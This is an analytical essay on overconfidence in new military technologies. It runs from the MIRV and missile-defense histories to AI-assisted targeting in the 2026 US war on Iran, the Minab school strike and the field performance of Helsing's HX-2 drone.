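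Russia's recovery has also been uneven. It has learned to hold ground and to advance slowly with heavy losses, but it has not regained the ability to win quickly. CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure* measures its rate of advance in meters per day. Russia has also struggled to protect its own territory. Ukrainian drones and long-range missiles have reached Moscow and St. Petersburg, and attacks on Crimea have disrupted fuel supplies, cut off electricity and closed beaches.

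## Why overconfidence in new weapons survives contrary evidence

In many of the cases so far, someone in authority saw evidence of trouble and explained it away. Britain's Royal Tank Corps blamed a commander when its tanks lost an exercise, and the US Navy blamed submarine captains when its torpedoes failed. In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, Herbert Lin, who studies technology and security at Stanford University, attributes this habit to psychology, military culture and competition for money. He writes about how the United States buys weapons, so he explains the sources of false optimism better than how it leads to war.

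### Errors of judgment

People who commit the *planning fallacy* forecast from a project's best case and ignore how similar projects turned out. Their forecasts should therefore stay too optimistic, even when they know the record. American missile defense fits this pattern fairly well. In 1961 an army research director testified that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of Nike Zeus, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors meant to stop Soviet missiles. In 1966 the secretary of the army said that engineers had solved all the major problems of its successor. The United States opened one operational site in 1975 and closed it within months, because it cost too much and might not have stopped a large attack. The engineers may have been right that an interceptor could hit a warhead, but the system had to do more than that.

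*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and to dismiss evidence against it. It predicts that people will search for excuses after a failure but accept a success without asking questions. The navy treated the Mark 14 torpedo this way, trusting easy practice runs but doubting the captains who missed in combat. (The related habit of trusting a machine's output too readily comes up in "Where the comparison with military AI breaks down".)

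*Motivated reasoning* means demanding less proof for welcome conclusions than for unwelcome ones. In 1983 Caspar Weinberger, the US defense secretary, said that a shield against Soviet missiles was "so eminently desirable that we can and will find solutions" to any problem. His department spent tens of billions of dollars on the Strategic Defense Initiative, but Lin notes that the program never brought a defensive weapon into service. Weinberger was also promoting the program, so his speech is imperfect evidence of what he believed.

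### From confidence to attack

In *Dead Certain*, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) describe an experiment they published in 2006 on whether overconfident people are more likely to start wars. About 200 volunteers played a war game over a computer network, as leaders of fictional countries in a dispute over diamonds. Before playing, they predicted how well they would do compared with the others. The men were overconfident on average, but the women were not. The more overconfident players were more likely to attack.

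The researchers tried a different design in 2007 because people may attack in a game simply to win it. They gave 130 men at a California university three written crisis scenarios: a hijacked airliner, a Taliban revival in Afghanistan and a possible coup in Latin America. Each man chose concession, negotiation or force, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely his choice was to succeed. The more confident men chose more aggressive policies.

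This second experiment measured confidence rather than overconfidence, since nobody could know which policies would have worked. Each man also reported his confidence in the option he had picked, so some may have chosen force for other reasons and then felt sure of it. Lieber raises much the same objection to the historical evidence. The men decided alone after reading about a page of text, while a cabinet has advisers and usually much more to lose.

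Better evidence about governments comes from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a survey of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chances that various statements about world affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. About 96 percent of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain in every judgment.

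An error of this size would cause a war only in some situations. Arland's cabinet, in the earlier example, would attack whenever it thought its chance of success was above 50 percent, so it would attack whether its estimate was 57 or 90 percent. If it instead needed a 70 percent chance, the error would lead it into a war it would otherwise have avoided.

The survey measured quick answers, and careful work can produce different results. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that they were not confident enough. Overconfidence is common among officials, but a good process can correct it. Even two minutes of training significantly reduced it in the survey.

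### Culture and money

American officers admire a "can-do" attitude, which means putting the mission first and never giving up. If this attitude encourages false optimism, bad news should get milder as it moves up the chain of command. The army spent at least $19 billion on Future Combat Systems, a program begun in the early 2000s to link lighter vehicles, drones, sensors and guided weapons, before canceling it. Researchers at RAND found that managers believed they had to stay positive, rather than dwell on problems, to keep people motivated. The same attitude helps engineers solve hard problems, so a fair test of its effect would have to compare failed programs with successful ones.

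Rivalry between the services should make each one overrate its own weapons and doubt those of the others. In 1976 the navy questioned the future of strategic bombers in a paper, and the air force answered with a 19-page, paragraph-by-paragraph rebuttal. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long describe this exchange in *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs*, edited by Krepon, Wheeler and Mason (2016). Rivalry can also limit optimism, because the navy had strong reason to look for weaknesses in the air force's case.

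Some program managers overstate what a weapon will do because they need the money. Those who know they are exaggerating will probably avoid promises that anyone can hold them to. The head of the navy's missile office did this in the 1960s, though to fend off a demand rather than to get funds. When the Pentagon pressed his office to make its new Poseidon submarine missile more accurate, he promised to double the accuracy of the previous missile, but only as a "goal" and not as a "requirement", so that nobody could fault him for missing it.

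Lin admits that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a manager believes his own claims. This affects the choice of remedy, because training may help a manager who is honestly mistaken, but one who is knowingly exaggerating has to be penalized for it.

### The fallacy of the last move

The physicist Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, coined the term *fallacy of the last move* in 1969 for the belief that a new weapon will bring a lasting advantage, as if the enemy would not respond. Lin's main example is the MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle), which lets one missile send several nuclear warheads to separate targets.

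*Herbert York's statement to Subcommittee on Arms Control* (1970) explains how the United States came to build MIRVs, multiple warheads carried on one missile and aimed separately. In 1958 a Pentagon committee listed multiple warheads among the ways an attacker could overwhelm a missile defense. Engineers first planned to scatter the warheads over one target area, then found ways to aim each one separately. For several years this was mostly a contest between American designers of missiles and American designers of defenses. By 1965 the Soviet Union was building its own defenses, and the United States decided to deploy MIRVs to be sure of getting through. York calculated that the United States was adding about 5,000 warheads in response to about 70 Soviet interceptors around Moscow.

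According to Lin, American policymakers assumed that for a generation nobody would match their skill at making small warheads. In August 1971 the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, called MIRVs the last frontier of American advantage in strategic nuclear weapons. The phrase is ambiguous, since he might also have used it if he expected to lose that advantage soon. But sixteen months before Laird's remark, York had told senators that the Soviets were already testing a missile with three warheads. He thought it might not yet be a true MIRV, but had no doubt that they could build one soon.

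The United States deployed its first MIRVs in 1970. In 1972 it signed SALT I, an arms agreement that limited the number of missile launchers but not MIRVs. Leaving MIRVs uncontrolled was meant to make up for the larger number of Soviet launchers. By early 1974 the Soviets had tested three new long-range missiles with MIRVs, according to the Congressional Record. They deployed the first that year, ending an American lead of about four years. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) reports that the Soviets were soon adding about 500 warheads a year to their land-based force, while the American land-based force had about 2,200 in total. Soviet missiles were also larger, so each could carry more or heavier warheads.

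MIRVs made it easier to destroy an enemy's missiles on the ground. Suppose Arland and Besk each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, Arland would use all 1,000 missiles to destroy 500 of Besk's. With three warheads per missile, 667 missiles could destroy all 1,000 silos. With ten, 200 would be enough, and Arland would have 800 left. Each government has a reason to fire first in a crisis, because its missiles may not survive if it waits. An official history by the US Department of Defense likewise says that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles could have destroyed the Minuteman force, the main American land-based missiles.

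York showed that American MIRVs could be as dangerous in this way as Soviet ones, though some American officials thought only the Soviet ones were, because their warheads were so much more powerful. A Soviet warhead of five megatons had 25 times the explosive power of an American one of 200 kilotons. But the distance at which an explosion can destroy a silo grows only with the cube root of its power, so the Soviet warhead could do so from only about 2.9 times as far away. An American warhead that landed a third as far from a silo would therefore be as effective against it, and American missiles were rapidly becoming more accurate.

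The Soviets were probably never tempted to use this advantage. *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021) finds "precisely zero evidence" that they ever contemplated attacking American silos. Such an attack would also have left American submarines able to retaliate. MIRVs led to many more warheads and a great deal of fear, but the claim that they brought nuclear war closer rests mostly on calculations like the one about Arland and Besk.

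The United States might also have built MIRVs even if it had expected the Soviets to copy them quickly. Green and Long argue that American leaders wanted to improve the nuclear balance because they thought it affected both Soviet diplomacy and the confidence of their allies. A four-year lead could have been worthwhile for those reasons. In the same book, the Russian analysts Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin argue that limits on MIRVs in the late 1960s or early 1970s would have made the rivalry far less intense and dangerous.

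The failure to agree on such limits also had other causes. Krepon (2016) quotes a judgment that refusing to ban MIRVs was "the key decision in the entire history of SALT I" and harmed American security. But according to the same passage, it is doubtful that President Nixon could have overcome the Pentagon's resistance to a MIRV ban combined with tight limits on missile defenses, and then won Soviet agreement. A more realistic forecast of the Soviet response would have strengthened the case for a ban, but might not have produced one.

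### Amara's law

The futurist Roy Amara proposed that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. Lin thinks this describes military technology well. Early forecasters concentrate on a technology's most obvious use, which often disappoints, and miss the indirect uses that appear later. Kathleen Hicks, a former US deputy defense secretary, gave the example of electricity, which armies rarely used to electrocute enemies but came to depend on for radio and radar.

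Amara's law says that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. As usually stated, the law is almost impossible to refute because it does not say when the short run ends. Its defenders can call any disappointment a short-run effect and any later success a long-run one. They also tend to choose examples from technologies that succeeded, which leaves out cases like the navy's canceled rail gun, where there may be no long-run effect to underestimate.

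A researcher could test the law by collecting dated forecasts for a large group of weapons, including canceled ones, and comparing them with the results after five and twenty-five years. If Amara was right, the five-year forecasts should be too high on average and the twenty-five-year forecasts too low. Lin's examples are not such a test. Until someone runs one, the law is a useful reminder to ask about indirect effects but a poor basis for predicting what a particular weapon will do.

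### When the optimists are right

The history of GPS shows that doubt can be mistaken too. In the 1970s many people questioned whether it would work, and in 1977 government auditors complained that its future users had not formally established a need for it. At the start of the 1991 Gulf War, a portable receiver weighed eight kilograms and was difficult to use. Nearly every American vehicle, aircraft and guided weapon now relies on GPS, and the military worries that it depends on the system too much. GPS also fits poorly with the first half of Amara's law, that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run, since many people underestimated GPS from the beginning.

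Dominic Johnson, who led the war-game research, argues elsewhere that some overconfidence is useful because it encourages people to seize opportunities and keep going after setbacks. Lin agrees that nobody would develop anything new without some optimism.

Going to war with a new weapon requires more confidence than funding it. Suppose a program costs $500 million, has a 10 percent chance of working, and would be worth $10 billion if it did. Its expected value is $1 billion, so it is worth funding even though it will probably fail. An engineer who wrongly puts the chance at 90 percent would also fund it. A government that went to war because of that estimate could lose far more than $500 million, and could not cancel the war as easily as the program.

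### Lin's two remedies

Lin first proposes assessing new weapons more realistically. Program managers should understand the technology, bring in independent reviewers early, and release money in stages as the weapon passes agreed tests. This would help with both honest error and exaggeration, because a manager who promised too much would lose funding when the test results came in. But it works only if somebody is willing to act on bad results. The navy had several critical reports on its air-to-air missiles before 1968 and did little about them.

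Technical reviewers can also miss the enemy's response. MIRVs worked, so reviewers who checked only whether they were ready would have approved them. To anticipate the Soviet response, they would have had to ask how soon the Soviets could build their own and what would then happen to American silos.

Lin's second remedy is to let units in the field try out small, cheap ideas and adapt them quickly. In Vietnam, American soldiers put scavenged armor and machine guns on trucks to protect supply convoys from ambush, and they could soon see whether the trucks helped. Lin estimates that less than 1 percent of the $384.3 billion the Pentagon planned to invest in weapons and research in 2026 would go to locally driven innovation. He accepts that this approach cannot work for something as expensive as a warship.

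Small experiments also need careful checking. If twenty units each try a different useless device, and each device has a 5 percent chance of looking good by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will look good (1 − 0.95²⁰). If only that unit reports its results, headquarters may buy the device for everyone. A second trial by another unit would expose most such flukes, but in peacetime neither unit would have a real enemy trying to defeat the device.

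## The war on Iran since February 2026 and belief in AI-assisted air power

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. President Donald Trump had said the war would be over within six weeks, according to Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. The war was still unresolved in December. American forces had used AI to help choose targets on a larger scale than ever before, and some critics think this encouraged leaders to expect a quick victory. But the published accounts of Trump's decision point more to his belief that Iran's government was too weak to hold out.

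### From the first strikes to December

An Israeli military official said that three strikes within a minute killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, and about 40 senior figures (Fortune, 2026). American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives a total of 13,000 targets after one month, or about 430 a day. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* gives more than 13,000 after 38 days, or about 340 a day.

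Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases across the region. On March 3 a naval commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that protects Iran's clerical government, said Iran controlled the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Persian Gulf's oil and gas. On March 8 a council of clerics named Khamenei's son Mojtaba as the new supreme leader. Iran rejected a 15-point American peace plan, but on April 8 the two sides agreed to a two-week ceasefire, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026).

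The United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in June. It soon broke down, as Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait and the United States retaliated, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). By July 14 American forces had bombed Iran four days in a row and reimposed a naval blockade of its ports. In early August Trump called off further strikes so that talks could restart, according to Jeyaretnam's *With Iran, Trump Says Fighting Is Off and Talks Are On* (2026). He then relied mainly on sanctions and the blockade.

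By late August the war had killed an estimated 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members. In November The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026) put the American toll at 23. That month the Senate narrowly rejected a resolution to restrict Trump's power to continue the war, and he was reportedly considering another round of extensive strikes.

On December 5 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the United States could choose between diplomacy and a new war. Iran had offered to reopen the strait within two days if Washington ended the war on all fronts, lifted its oil sanctions and blockade, and met several other conditions. The commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy said traffic had fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month to five or six a day, according to Global Times' *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).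 That would be a drop of about 95 percent, though the commander had reason to exaggerate Iran's control.

### What Maven did and what people decided

The software company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted communications and older records to identify and rank possible targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven also helped officers choose weapons. Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary words.

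It is unclear how much Claude did. The Washington Institute calls it an additional "reasoning layer", while The Decoder cites reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if that number is right, Claude may have mostly ranked sites that analysts had listed years earlier.

The main benefit was speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said intelligence about threats now reached aircrews in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes. Israel had used similar targeting systems for years, so the technology was not entirely untested, but the US military had not relied on it so heavily before.

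People still made the important decisions. Trump chose to go to war, commanders set the campaign's aims, and officers gave final approval for strikes. The defense analyst John Arquilla doubts this approval was much of a safeguard. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026), he calculates that at about 500 targets a day, an officer would have had just under three minutes for each one.

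This calculation assumes that officers reviewed one target at a time. Twenty teams working around the clock could have given each target nearly an hour, and planners could have studied many of the sites before the war. Arquilla's figure therefore does not show how long people spent on each target, though it is a good reason to ask how many people checked them.

### What Trump heard before the war

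On February 11 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, made the case for war to Trump at the White House. The fullest account of the next two weeks is *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by The Irish Times. American intelligence officials divided Netanyahu's proposal into four parts. They thought the United States could kill Khamenei and cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbors, but they considered a popular uprising and a new secular government unrealistic. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, called the plans for regime change "farcical".

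Trump also heard warnings from Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The table compares the main forecasts with the results, as reported mostly by Ynet, Just Security and Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026).

| Forecast in February | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A few weeks would be enough to destroy Iran's missile program | Netanyahu | Iran lost many launchers and factories but was still firing missiles months later |
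| Iran would be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz | Netanyahu | Iran closed it |
| Iran was unlikely to hit American interests in nearby countries | Netanyahu | Iran struck Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, Iraq and Jordan |
| Bombing could help Iranians overthrow the government | Netanyahu | The government survived |
| Killing Khamenei could bring a harder-line government | Gabbard | His successor is considered at least as hard-line |
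| A long campaign would run down American weapons stocks | Caine | Stocks of munitions and interceptors are strained |

Trump accepted that an uprising might not happen. He said regime change would be "their problem", and he remained interested in killing Iran's leaders and dismantling its armed forces. He dismissed the danger to the strait because he assumed Iran would give in before closing it.

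Caine may have made his warnings easier to ignore. He told Trump that interceptors would run short, but also that the United States had an almost unlimited supply of cheap guided bombs. Trump apparently thought the bombs made up for the shortage of interceptors.

Trump's expectation of a quick war was therefore too optimistic given the evidence he had at the time. Much of this account comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to show that they saw the trouble coming. But in March, Gabbard and Ratcliffe publicly told senators that the administration had known Iran would target the strait, according to The Washington Times (2026). They would not say what they had told Trump.

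### Why he expected to win quickly

O'Connor writes that the administration and the military placed unprecedented faith in automated systems. The best evidence is Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's promise in January of a new era of American dominance through an "AI-first" strategy. Hegseth was also the cabinet's strongest supporter of the war. Cooper praised AI tools in March, but the war had already begun, and he was talking about making decisions faster than the enemy could react.

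Neither detailed account of Trump's deliberations mentions AI, but it may have affected them indirectly. At the final meeting, on February 26, Hegseth told Trump that the military could complete the campaign in a certain time with a given level of forces. If Hegseth's planners had counted on Maven's speed, the estimate that Trump accepted reflected their faith in AI. This is plausible, but no public evidence supports it.

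Faith in a decapitation strike is a better-supported explanation, mainly for the war's timing. In late February American and Israeli officials learned that Khamenei would be meeting other leaders above ground in daylight, and Netanyahu urged Trump to act fast. Several advisers said Trump had effectively made up his mind by then. The CIA had told him it could probably kill Khamenei, but not that the government would fall as a result.

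On January 3, 2026, American commandos captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, without losing anyone, and this success "especially emboldened" Trump. Iran's mild response to the American bombing of its nuclear sites in June 2025 also encouraged him to expect a quick war.

Neither success was good evidence of how a war against Iran's government would go. The Venezuelan raid had to capture only one man. Chatham House argues that Iran's response in June was mild because it held back deliberately, to avoid a wider war and keep stronger options in reserve. Such restraint would have looked much like weakness from Washington. But a cautious government has far less reason to hold back once an enemy kills its leader and calls on its people to overthrow it.

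The evidence is strongest that American and Israeli leaders had a low opinion of the Iranian state. Netanyahu and senior aides told Trump that Iran was at its weakest in decades, and Trump ignored the most serious warning about the strait because he expected Iran to surrender quickly. This view had some basis, since Iran's economy was in trouble and the government had just put down nationwide protests. But a government that has lost much of its popular support can still have loyal security forces. Russia's leaders made a similar mistake about Ukraine in 2022.

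The public record does not support the idea that faith in AI was a cause of Trump's decision to attack Iran. If his advisers had told him that Maven would speed up targeting only a little, he would very probably have attacked anyway, because he would still have had his belief that Iran was weak, the success in Venezuela and the chance to kill Khamenei.

An accurate forecast of the war's length could have mattered much more. Trump had promised voters no new wars, and his party faced midterm elections in November, which it went on to lose. He had alternatives. Secretary of State Marco Rubio preferred to keep up economic pressure, Vice President JD Vance had argued for a more limited strike if there had to be one, and Trump's negotiators thought they could probably reach some kind of agreement within months. If Trump had expected nine months of war and a closed strait, he might well have chosen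 one of these options.

He might have attacked despite such a forecast. He considered Iran uniquely dangerous, and Netanyahu argued that delay would make a later war worse. Iran could build missiles and drones faster and more cheaply than the United States could build interceptors. Israel might also have attacked alone and drawn the United States in. The belief in a quick war probably helped cause an attack on this scale, but a smaller attack could have happened without it.

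### Speed and victory

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". Arquilla blames the US Air Force's obsession with tempo. He describes an initiative that aims to hit 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave less than four seconds for each. Their criticisms better explain how the United States fought than why it went to war.

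By July Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the military had "mostly exhausted" its list of targets. A faster system exhausts the list sooner. Suppose Arland is bombing Besk, which has 5,000 targets worth hitting and a 20 percent chance of surrendering after it loses them all. Arland can hit 200 a day by its old methods, or 1,000 with new software. The software shortens the campaign from 25 days to five, but it raises the chance of surrender only if Besk would have used the other 20 days to repair the damage, move its weapons or otherwise strengthen its position.

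The older argument for paralyzing an enemy with simultaneous strikes rests on this possible benefit, and the opening of the war gives that argument some support. According to Just Security, the first attacks moved faster than Iran could respond, but no further operation was ready to exploit the confusion. The later pauses gave Iran time to recover. Killing Khamenei on the first day also used up the United States' most powerful threat before bargaining began, and convinced his successors that they were fighting for survival.

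Iran then found a strategy that was hard to defeat from the air. It could threaten ships with mines, small boats and missiles launched from the shore, all of which are cheap and fairly easy to replace. In 2002 Van Riper had used speedboats and shore-launched missiles to sink much of a simulated American fleet. Iran has not needed to sink ships on that scale, because a believable threat is enough to keep most merchant ships away.

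Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems mostly performed as programmed, which is compatible with Feldstein's criticism. Maven could help the military find and strike targets, but people still had to work out why destroying them would make Iran surrender. Holtzendorff's submarines likewise sank as much shipping as he had promised but did not force Britain to make peace.

Judged by the narrower aims its defenders cite, the campaign achieved a good deal. At the February 26 meeting, Rubio opposed a war for regime change but said the United States could destroy the missile program. The United States quickly won control of the air and hit Iran's missile sites and navy, and American and Israeli strikes hit the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In March, Gabbard described Iran's government as "intact but largely degraded", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Cooper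 says American forces achieved their military objectives in less than forty days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region.

The war's success is hard to measure. Chatham House says there is no reliable public estimate of how many missiles Iran has left or can still make. Nobody has verified where much of its enriched uranium is, and doing so would require inspectors on the ground. Iran also gained a means of pressure that it was not using before the war, when the Strait of Hormuz was open.

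### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, next to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Reported death tolls range from 156 to 182. O'Connor reported 156 civilians killed, including 120 children. Michigan Public (2026) gave at least 165 in March, and Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gave at least 175. Iranian state media counted 182 dead, 168 of them children.

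On March 7 Trump said, without giving evidence, that Iran was responsible. The next day, according to ProPublica, the investigative group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. Of the countries fighting, only the United States is known to have Tomahawks. A preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, and the military opened a formal investigation.

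Officials told reporters that the military had relied on outdated intelligence and thought the school was a Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to Arquilla, the data predated the school's opening about ten years ago, and nobody checked it against recent satellite images. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike. The people choosing targets missed the analyst's note, partly because the military's computer systems did not share information, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarizes.

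Reports disagree about how much to blame AI. Sources told Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people were responsible. Later, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old satellite images and staff cuts, as Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, recounts. Both could be right. People failed to update the record, and trust in the software may have made them less likely to question it. (The case of a misidentified Chinese ship comes up in "Where the comparison with military AI breaks down".)

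A slower process could have made the same mistake. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites earlier American strikes, including one in 2015 that hit a medical facility in Afghanistan and killed at least 42 people. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this kind of error.

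Speed also increases the number of mistakes. If one target record in 500 were dangerously out of date and nobody caught the errors, a campaign against 2,000 targets would include about four strikes based on outdated records, and one against 13,000 would include about 26. To keep the number at four, the military would have to catch 22 of the 26 errors before striking.

Investigators sent their findings to Central Command, Cooper's headquarters, in April. Egypt Independent reported that an official attributed the delay since then to the need to examine failures going back years. In July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by late November, so the public does not know what Maven displayed about the school, who reviewed it, or how long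 they had.

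## Lessons that carry over to untested military AI

The US military used AI on a large scale against Iran but has published very little about the software's accuracy. People who want to know how such systems might fall short of expectations therefore look at older weapons. A lesson from an older weapon applies to a new one only if the cause of the old mistake is present again.

The Mark 14 torpedo shows how to use this rule. Its faults stayed hidden partly because live trials were expensive, which is usually not a problem for a cheap drone that its maker can fly hundreds of times. But the US Navy also measured the wrong thing in its practice runs, and an army can easily make the same kind of mistake with AI, for instance by counting how often soldiers use a program instead of how often it is right.

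Four lessons from the earlier cases need checking in this way. Trials under favorable conditions overstate performance, how a device is used matters more than the device itself, enemies respond, and institutions that want a system tend to judge it leniently.

### Distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions an AI system was trained or tested on and the conditions in which it is used. Engineers train a program to recognize trucks on thousands of labeled pictures until its answers match the labels, rather than writing out rules for it. The program may then depend on features that happened to be common in those pictures, such as a clear outline against grass, and fail when snow or netting hides them.

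Suppose Arland's drone recognizes 95 percent of Besk's trucks in the open but only 40 percent of those under netting. On a test range where nine trucks in ten stand in the open, it recognizes 89.5 percent. At the front, where Besk hides seven in ten, the same drone recognizes 56.5 percent (0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 40). Arland could have predicted this drop by testing hidden trucks separately and estimating how many Besk would hide, but it could not have predicted the effect of something missing from the range altogether.

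One cause of earlier mistaken beliefs also applies to military AI, because testers still choose the conditions and no enemy interferes. Training adds another problem. Lindsay (2023) points out in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that war is rare and unpredictable, and that AI's success in peaceful commerce may therefore be a poor guide to its performance in combat.

### The HX-2 in Ukraine

The HX-2, made by the German company Helsing, is a *loitering munition*, a drone that can circle while searching for a target and then dive into it. Its software picks out a possible target, a human pilot confirms it, and the drone flies the rest of the way by itself.

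| Setting | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled tests | Almost 100 percent hits | Helsing |
| Front-line tests with a Ukrainian brigade, 2025 | 25 percent took off | German defense ministry presentation |
| Use in Ukraine | 5 hits in 14 cases | Ukrainian document sent to the German ministry |
| Three-week trial in Portugal, autumn 2026 | 100 percent hits | Helsing |

The take-off figure comes from a January 2026 Bloomberg report, summarized in BB.LV's *Ukraine Suspends Orders for German HX-2 Drones After Frontline Issues* (2026). The newspaper Die Welt reported the five hits, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*. With only 14 cases, the true hit rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 13 to 65 percent, but even 65 percent is far below what Helsing reported from its tests.

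Much of the trouble had little to do with distribution shift. The catapults had mechanical faults, some drones lacked AI components they were supposed to have, and the video link was unstable. The Sparrow missile also failed often with no enemy present. But jamming near the front, which was a difference between the test range and the war, also cut the drones' links with their operators, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026).

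Helsing rejected the criticism. The company told reporters that it expected test results to "translate well into high hit rates on the battlefield," even under jamming, according to RBC-Ukraine. It also denied that Ukraine had suspended orders. Helsing said more than six Ukrainian units had requested the HX-2, including one that wanted over 1,000 more after trying it at the front, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*.

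Helsing later said that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment of their wartime performance, according to DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026). This is a fair objection to critics who rely on small numbers, but it applies equally to the company's confidence.

A DW reporter watched a crew use the HX-2 drone near Pokrovsk in March 2026, on a day the crew had chosen for its clear forecast. The motor did not start at first. The drone took off on the second attempt, but the sky clouded over and the pilot had trouble navigating, so the crew gave up. On a later flight in better weather, the drone hit a truck. If testers also wait for clear days, their results will not show how much the drone depends on the weather.

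By October the reports were more favorable. According to an industry source in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026), Ukrainians had flown thousands of missions with the drone and wanted more. Helsing said that the perfect score in Portugal included moving targets and that satellite navigation was jammed throughout. That is a much harder test than one with fixed targets and no jamming. But the complaints from the front had been about the radio link to the operator, and the company's description of the trial does not mention that link.

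The lesson about friendly trials therefore carries over, though a system that starts badly in combat may improve. A sergeant in the same Ukrainian unit told DW that Helsing's simpler HF-1 drone also did badly at first. After the company made changes soldiers had asked for, the drone hit more than half of its targets near Pokrovsk.

### Crews and methods

French tanks in 1940 had good guns and armor, but these did not make up for their overworked commanders. Military AI also depends on people, because somebody has to decide what to do with its output. The HX-2 drone can detect a vehicle but not whether an earlier strike has already destroyed it, so its value depends partly on the pilot and on the scouts who find targets for it.

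In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq, running largely in automatic mode, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) use this case in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* to show what can happen when crews learn to trust a machine unconditionally. A Defense Science Board task force found that once the system's assumptions stopped holding, the operators had no way to question its sensor data. Patriot had decades of testing behind it, so better hardware tests might not have prevented these deaths.

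The policy center Perry World House, in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how AI moves parts of sensing, targeting and judgment from people into the system, which changes the jobs of everyone around it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that psychology and organizational behavior will shape the risks for nuclear forces more than the technology will. Old habits can also stop a force from using a good device. According to War on the Rocks, conventional ideas about war hindered French work on radar between the world wars as much as bureaucracy did.

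The lesson that a working system can still fail in the hands of an unprepared organization carries over readily to untested military AI. It is harder to show that method matters *more* than the device, since no crew could have hit anything with an HX-2 that never left its catapult.

### Jamming, decoys and corrupted data

Enemies respond to a new weapon because they have a strong reason to and usually have some time to do it. Both conditions hold for AI. According to reports noted in a briefing to the British Parliament and cited by Defence24, Russian electronic warfare caused 75 percent of Ukraine's drone losses.

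Self-guiding drones are partly an answer to jamming, because they need no radio link for the last part of the flight. The enemy's obvious next step is to fool the drone's vision. Since the HX-2 cannot distinguish a wreck from a working truck, wrecks already on the battlefield could serve as decoys unless the pilot notices.

A countermeasure against one weapon can also make another more valuable. The industry source quoted by Rozouvan said Russia's jamming of Starlink, the satellite internet service, keeps other drones away from targets near Donetsk. The HX-2 does not use Starlink, and some Ukrainian units praise it for reaching those targets.

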